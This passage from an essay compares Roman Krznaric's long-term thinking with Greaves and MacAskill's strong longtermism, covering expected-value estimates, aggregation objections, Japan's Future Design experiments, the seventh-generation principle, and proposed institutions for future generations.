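Krznaric's minimum for long-term thinking is 100 years. In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people judging an action could often begin by ignoring "all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years", and that these effects would do little more than break ties.

As Samuel pointed out, the revised version of June 2021 omits this passage. The argument changed less than this suggests, because Greaves and MacAskill still start the far future about a century from now and still hold that it matters most, though they say that benefits before then need not be small in absolute terms. Their far future therefore begins about where Krznaric thinks long-term thinking should start, but he does not propose ignoring the century before that.

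Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, wrote that Krznaric's long-term thinking "can almost be viewed as presentist", meaning biased towards the next 100 years. She treats 100 years as the horizon of his view, but he set it as the minimum. Her remark fits his practical advice better, because someone who looks for measures that also help people now will tend to choose ones whose benefits come within a few decades.

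### Effects that last

Greaves accepts that people often do not know the long-run effects of their actions, a problem she calls moral cluelessness. A decision to go shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may change who meets whom, and so who is alive in 500 years. She and MacAskill think people can disregard such effects because nobody has reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. A more serious worry is that the effects people can predict will fade, so that a project meant to help people in the year 3000 makes no difference by 2100.

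She told Samuel that her answer is to look for "lock-in", meaning changes that last for a very long time. The article's examples are international norms on carbon emissions or nuclear bombs, and rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Extinction is the clearest case because it would be permanent, while a humanity that avoided it might go on for millions of years, so anything that changes the odds of extinction has a lasting effect.

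This reply works well for extinction but less well for treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban a class of nuclear missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019. Lock-in can also preserve a mistake. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They reply that people can only act on what they know, and they say their own estimates already allow for this kind of ignorance.

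Several of Krznaric's ecological causes pass Greaves's test, because extinct species do not come back and a melted ice sheet could take many thousands of years to re-form.

Greaves and MacAskill repeated their calculations with smaller future populations to see how much their case depends on a huge future. The figures below show how many future lives each $100 would save on average. Mosquito nets save 0.025 lives per $100, counting only their near-term benefits.

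| $100 spent on | If 10^24 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If 10^14 people are still to come, only AI safety beats mosquito nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but for AI, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that a billion dollars, spent well, would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Anyone who doubts the much larger population estimates therefore has to trust a guess about how well people can steer a new technology in order to favor longtermist spending over mosquito nets. Krznaric doubts that people can foresee even the technology's knock-on effects.

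Greaves and MacAskill also say their argument depends on how little anyone was spending on these problems. In 2021 the only major foundation focused on AI risk gave it less than $30 million a year. If a large share of the new money from Anthropic goes to the same work, each extra $100 will probably achieve less.

### Helping now and later

Krznaric told Samuel that he wants to find "the sweet spot between our self-interest today and the future". Voters are more likely to accept a measure that helps people now, and they can see fairly soon whether it works. Samuel adds that caring for a place is less demanding than giving up most of what one has for the far future.

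Greaves told Samuel that she feels awful when she walks past a homeless person, because she gives to longtermist causes instead. She said that committing herself fully to strong longtermism is "like you're standing on a pin over a chasm", since the effort may achieve nothing when it could certainly have helped somebody. Samuel also suggested to her that justice might give people alive now a stronger claim, for example to reparations for slavery. Greaves answered that we might owe justice to future people too. Krznaric might well share Samuel's objection, given his concern with racial injustice.

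The sweet spot's weakness is that it can miss a rare catastrophe that people alive now have little reason to worry about. Greaves and MacAskill put the odds of an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million, and say that finding the remaining undetected asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion. Even if the impact killed all eight billion people alive today, the expected toll would be about 53 deaths. The same money spent on mosquito nets would save some 300,000 people. Only the lives of people not yet born could justify the search, and on the lowest estimate in the table there are too few of them to do so.

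The gap is narrower for the dangers that worry longtermists most. If Ord is even roughly right about engineered pandemics and AI, people alive today have good reason to want protection from them, and Krznaric's approach would support it.

Greaves and MacAskill would find it "surprising and suspicious" if the action that did the most good now were also the best for the far future. Moreno doubts it too. She grants that nuclear disarmament served both present and future people, but a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI research has to favour one group or the other. Krznaric claims only that some actions are good for both, so this is a less serious problem for him than it would be if he claimed that his sweet spot was the best choice for each generation. His weaker claim is easier to defend but less useful to a donor deciding what to do first.

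### Adding up tiny claims

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, asks whether it is fair to add up very small benefits to a vast number of people and weigh the total against a large benefit to a few. This more recent objection, which Krznaric is not known to have made, would apply even if longtermists had all their probabilities right.

She imagines a philanthropist called Arthur, who can fund either an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or research on AI security. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his funding would halve that risk. The research would save fifty lives in expectation, so an expected-value calculation favours it over the operation.

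Curran asks us to compare people one at a time. Helping the patients would almost certainly save each of them, while helping the hundred million would raise each person's chance of survival by one in two million. She compares this with a bystander who can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man. She thinks the bystander has to save the man, however many passengers would be late as a result.

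A longtermist might reply that fifty deaths count the same however small each person's risk was beforehand. Curran answers that fifty is only an average. The catastrophe will kill either everyone in the country or nobody, so Arthur's money could never save exactly fifty people. It will almost certainly save no one, and he would have to tell the ten patients so.

Her objection doesn't apply to measures that are likely to help future people, such as leaving money in trust, and she allows that people who would otherwise be very badly off may have a stronger claim. She admits that the same reasoning would count against many ordinary precautions against natural disasters, and she suspects that no moral theory can both support rescuing the man on the track and allow us to guard against such risks.

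Krznaric would face that drawback too. When one city cuts its emissions, it very slightly lowers each future person's risk of drought or flood, and much of the long-term case for the cuts comes from adding those small reductions together.

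## Representing people not yet born

Krznaric and MacAskill both complain that democracy disenfranchises people not yet born. In a 2020 interview headed *Future generations are disenfranchised in the same way that slaves and women*, Krznaric compares them with groups that earlier democracies kept from voting. MacAskill, quoted by The Conversation, points out that future people cannot vote, lobby, trade with us or march in the streets, and calls them "utterly disenfranchised". Like Krznaric, he presents his cause as a continuation of civil rights and women's suffrage.

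The comparison is limited because women and enslaved people campaigned for themselves, and once they had the vote they could remove politicians who served them badly. A person who will be born in 2150 cannot vote today, so someone alive now has to speak for them, and they can never dismiss that representative.

The number of future people also makes representing them difficult. On Krznaric's figure of 6.75 trillion births, they would outnumber the living by more than 800 to one, so the living would have almost no seats in a parliament that gave everyone equal weight, which neither he nor MacAskill proposes.

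Some theorists doubt that future people have any claim to representation. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) describes Ludvig Beckman's argument that governments today do not rule over future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. Future people can repeal a tax, but they cannot reverse some other effects of today's decisions, such as the extinction of a species.

### Nobody's time

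Krznaric also compares the treatment of future people with colonialism. The British colonised Australia under a doctrine now called terra nullius, or "nobody's land", despite the claims of the Aboriginal people living there. Krznaric says people now treat the future as tempus nullius, "nobody's time", an empty territory where they can dump ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste. In Earth4All's *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking*, he blames the Global North in particular, says people in the Global South will suffer most, and calls for an "anticolonial struggle".

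This comparison makes the wrong look more like theft than like a missing vote. It fits carbon emissions and nuclear waste well, but extinction less well. The settlers took land from people who already existed, whereas if humanity died out, there would be no later people to take anything from. Barrett and Schmidt find the same gap in many theories of justice between generations, and ask whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came to exist. MacAskill can avoid the problem because he counts the loss of future lives as bad in itself. Krznaric would need another reason to object to extinction, beyond its effects on the people alive at the time.

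### The experiment in Yahaba

Krznaric's favourite example of giving future people a voice comes from Yahaba, a small town in north-eastern Japan. In 2015, 20 residents met to design policies for the town. Half spoke as themselves, while the other half put on ceremonial robes and imagined they were living in 2060. They debated whether to spend money on infrastructure or child care, and whether to promote renewable energy or industrial farming.

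The residents who spoke as themselves favoured policies that would improve their lives soon. Those in robes wanted heavy investment in health care and action on climate change, and they persuaded the others that this would be better for their grandchildren. In the end, the whole group agreed to act partly against its own immediate interests.

The method, called Future Design, comes from the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. Krznaric, quoted in *Here come the Time Rebels!* (2020), wrote that the seventh-generation principle "directly inspired" it. That principle, associated with the Haudenosaunee and other Indigenous peoples, is to weigh how a decision will affect people seven generations ahead.

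Saijo tells a slightly less direct story in *Beginning of Future Design*. At a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012, he suggested that some living people should play a future generation and negotiate with the rest. Laura Stranlund, his host's wife, replied that the Iroquois (the European name for the Haudenosaunee) had already done this. He read about them online back at his hotel. Saijo therefore had the basic idea before he heard of the Haudenosaunee, but he found their example moving, and his research group in Osaka named itself the Seventh-Generation Study Group. In the RSA's *Future Forebearers* (2021), he credits Stranlund's remark with stimulating Future Design.

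Saijo and his colleagues had tested the idea in a laboratory the year before Yahaba. Each group of three players represented one generation and chose between option A, which paid $36, and option B, which paid $27. Each choice of A cut both payments by $9 for all later generations. Five generations that always chose A would get $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, or $90 in all, while five that always chose B would get $135.

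Only 28% of ordinary groups chose B. When the experimenters asked one of the three players to speak for future generations, 60% of groups did, even though the other two could outvote that player. The effect is large for such a small change, and the players had real money at stake. But the roughly 200 players made up fewer than 70 groups, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

Later results are more mixed. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had people play alone. Players first imagined what the next generation would ask of them and then chose as themselves, which made them 15.8% more likely to pick the sustainable option. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, analysed 950 responses to a survey in Taiwan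 and found that imagining future generations made people 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax. However, nobody had to pay the tax, and some people may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

Kuo and colleagues also describe two disappointing studies. In Bangladesh the method worked in the countryside but had little effect in the city, and in another study it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

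The Yahaba trial shows that residents can take the role of future people seriously and that their neighbours may listen. It involved only 20 people in one town, so it cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the group in robes chose well. *Rethinking future generations* criticises methods of this kind for assuming that later people will want what people want now. That criticism applies to Yahaba, where people living in 2015 played the residents of 2060. Their successors will probably need health care and a stable climate, but the method would be less reliable on a question such as genetic enhancement, where values may change.

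The exercise also covered only 45 years, less than half of Krznaric's minimum for long-term thinking. Many people who were children in Yahaba in 2015 will still be alive in 2060.

### The seventh generation

Krznaric usually attributes the seventh-generation principle to "many Native American communities", which is rather vague. The best-known source is the Great Law, the oral constitution of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six nations. It instructs their leaders to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations", but that passage does not mention seven. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga, one of the six nations, wrote in 1980 that chiefs must make every decision with the seventh generation in mind.

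MacAskill also cites the Haudenosaunee, and more precisely. In *What We Owe the Future* he quotes both the Great Law and Lyons as evidence that concern for future people is common sense in many traditions, whereas Krznaric wants to adopt the Haudenosaunee principle as a way of making decisions.

The Great Law speaks of "the unborn of the future Nation", a particular people, but Krznaric and MacAskill both widen the idea to include everyone. Seven generations of 25 years would take a council about 175 years ahead, well past Krznaric's minimum but far short of the millions of years that longtermists consider. Some people put the living in the middle of the seven, as Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'* (2023) does, which gives a horizon of about 75 years. The essay also repeats a story that Haudenosaunee councils had a spokesperson for the seventh generation, but introduces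 it with "It is said". Yahaba's robes are closer to that story than to the Great Law.

Lyons published the principle himself, so quoting it is hardly objectionable. Krznaric's talk of colonising the future is more open to objection. Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar from Alaska, and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means giving land and life back to Indigenous peoples. They think people who use the word for other good causes can feel they have joined the struggle without giving anything up. They were not writing about Krznaric, but the criticism applies to him. He describes how settlers took Australia, yet none of his main proposals for reforming democracy would return land.

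### Guardians, assemblies, rights and cities

Krznaric has four such proposals. He wants official guardians of the future, citizens' assemblies, legal rights for future generations and self-governing cities.

Krznaric's main example of a guardian is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, a post created by a 2015 law. The commissioner examines how policies will affect people about 30 years from now. Krznaric calls this a good start but notes that Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, admitted that the post lacked power.

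A guardian with more power may not last as long. Israel had a stronger commissioner from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* concludes from these two cases that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to outlast an election. The Welsh post may have survived partly because it is weak.

Krznaric would therefore back up the guardians with citizens' assemblies, groups of residents chosen by lot to deliberate on policy. He would include people aged 12 and over and give the assemblies some power to enforce their decisions. Ireland's assembly, set up in 2016, could only advise, but its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it also shaped the country's climate plan. This is good evidence that such assemblies can settle divisive questions, but weaker evidence about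 how they would handle the distant future, since Irish voters were deciding a matter that affected them immediately.

To protect the legal rights of future people, Krznaric proposes making ecocide, the extensive destruction of the natural world, an international crime. He said in 2021 that legal struggles for these rights were "exploding around the world". In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court had ordered its government to cut emissions, and Germany's Constitutional Court had just ruled that the country's climate measures did too little to protect future generations. In April 2021 Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled against the expansion of the cement industry in parts of Punjab. The court called future generations a "great silent majority" that needs a voice, and cited Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor*.

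Other cases have gone badly, including one that twenty-one young Americans brought against their government over climate change in 2015. It ended ten years later without a trial when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it. Constitutions often give courts little to enforce. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler of the Legal Priorities Project, a longtermist research group, found in 2021 that 81 of 196 constitutions mentioned future generations, but only about 32 imposed a duty.

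Self-governing cities are the least convincing of the four proposals. A city can go further than its national government on transport or housing, but it cannot stop a pandemic or regulate an AI company on another continent. Krznaric also complains that nation states cooperate too little, and more self-governing cities would add to the number of governments that have to agree.

### Do longtermists neglect democracy?

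Ord's best-known proposal for government is less democratic in spirit, because it gives the public no new part in the decisions. In June 2021 he urged Britain to appoint a chief risk officer, who would look for extreme risks and prepare the country for them. The officer would only need to assume that future people would rather exist than not, and would not claim to speak for them. This avoids much of the guesswork in Yahaba.

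In their 2021 chapter, John and MacAskill come much closer to Krznaric's position. Two of their four proposed reforms would put people chosen by lot into national politics. The table compares their reforms with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Who would serve | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Krznaric's stronger guardians | Appointed officials | More than the Welsh commissioner has |
| Krznaric's citizens' assemblies | Residents aged 12 or over, by lot | Some power of enforcement |
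| Ord's chief risk officer | One official | To identify extreme risks and prepare for them |
| John and MacAskill's futures assembly | 50 to 250 citizens, by lot, for about two years | Advice only |
| John and MacAskill's upper house | Citizens by lot, some of them experts | Could block any law |

John and MacAskill's other two reforms concern information. They want governments to set up independent research institutes on long-term issues, and they cite the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies before Congress abolished it in 1995. They also want a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years. Lord Bird, a member of Britain's upper house, had proposed a similar bill that would have made public bodies consider effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law. John and MacAskill would set no time limit and would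 not discount a harm just because it lay centuries away.

The upper house is their most radical idea, and they call it speculative. Its members would receive their pensions decades later, and the amount would depend on how well their decisions had turned out. A later house might set that amount, knowing that its own successors would judge it. This would give members a reason to look beyond their term, but they would also help choose the targets they were measured against, so they might choose easy ones.

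MacAskill wants much the same kind of assembly as Krznaric and would eventually give an upper house chosen by lot a veto over national laws, so the charge that longtermists ignore democracy is wrong about him. But John and MacAskill expect the upper house to take decades or centuries to establish, and until then they would give their assembly less power than Krznaric would give his.

A better version of the charge is that if trillions of lives depend on a policy, its benefits might seem to outweigh the right of today's voters to reject it. Barrett and Schmidt take this seriously. They reply, mainly on practical grounds, that a government that declared a permanent emergency would probably abuse it, and that a tyranny that lasted forever is one of the disasters longtermists most fear.

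Barrett and Schmidt also cite evidence from Krznaric's own book. The Intergenerational Solidarity Index, devised by the scientist Jamie McQuilkin, scores countries on the environment and on long-term investment in health care and education. Democracies score much higher than autocracies, although Krznaric admits that China and Singapore are exceptions and that Britain came only 45th out of 122. Barrett and Schmidt knew of no other systematic attempt to measure this. The index cannot show that democracy causes the higher scores, because democracies also tend to be richer and can afford more schools and hospitals.

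Barrett and Schmidt argue that longtermism is more persuasive as a guide for governments than for individuals. A donor may have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, but a government has a much better chance, so it has less need to gamble on tiny probabilities. People also expect more impartiality from officials than from parents or friends. Applying longtermism to governments brings it closer to Krznaric's interest in changing institutions. Barrett and Schmidt also ask whether it is undemocratic for longtermism to depend so heavily on billionaires, but leave the question open.

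### After FTX

The best-known of those billionaires was Sam Bankman-Fried. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill had encouraged him to earn money to give away. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was funding the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker that MacAskill advised. FTX went bankrupt that November with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

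In September 2024, Krznaric appeared on EU Scream (2024), a podcast about European politics. The programme's description included the question of how a focus on future generations, his own cause, could "be kept separate from controversial ideas like Longtermism and Effective Altruism". It linked those ideas to Bankman-Fried but did not include Krznaric's answer.

Krznaric's ideas are hard to separate from effective-altruist longtermism. In *Longtermism*, Muñoz-Sueiro tries to distinguish longtermism from better kinds of long-term thinking. Her opening example of a longtermist is a member of the Long Now Foundation who told a gathering of Spanish basket weavers to ask how to be good ancestors. Krznaric, whose slogan this is, is a fellow of the foundation. Yet when she turns to better approaches, she praises the Welsh law on future generations, which he also admires. A government could refuse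 longtermist money, or tell its guardian of future people to protect rights instead of maximising expected value, but it would still be creating an institution that both camps recommend.

When the episode came out, the United Nations and the European Union were both expected to create posts for future generations. Later that month, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of its Pact for the Future. In the declaration, which is not legally binding, the Assembly took note of Secretary-General António Guterres's plan to appoint a special envoy but did not create the post.

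In December 2024 Glenn Micallef, a Maltese politician, became the EU's first commissioner for intergenerational fairness. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. In autumn 2025 the European Commission brought together about 150 people, chosen at random from across the EU, to advise on a strategy for intergenerational fairness planned for 2026. The panel resembled what both Krznaric and MacAskill had proposed, but it met for only three weekends and could only make recommendations.
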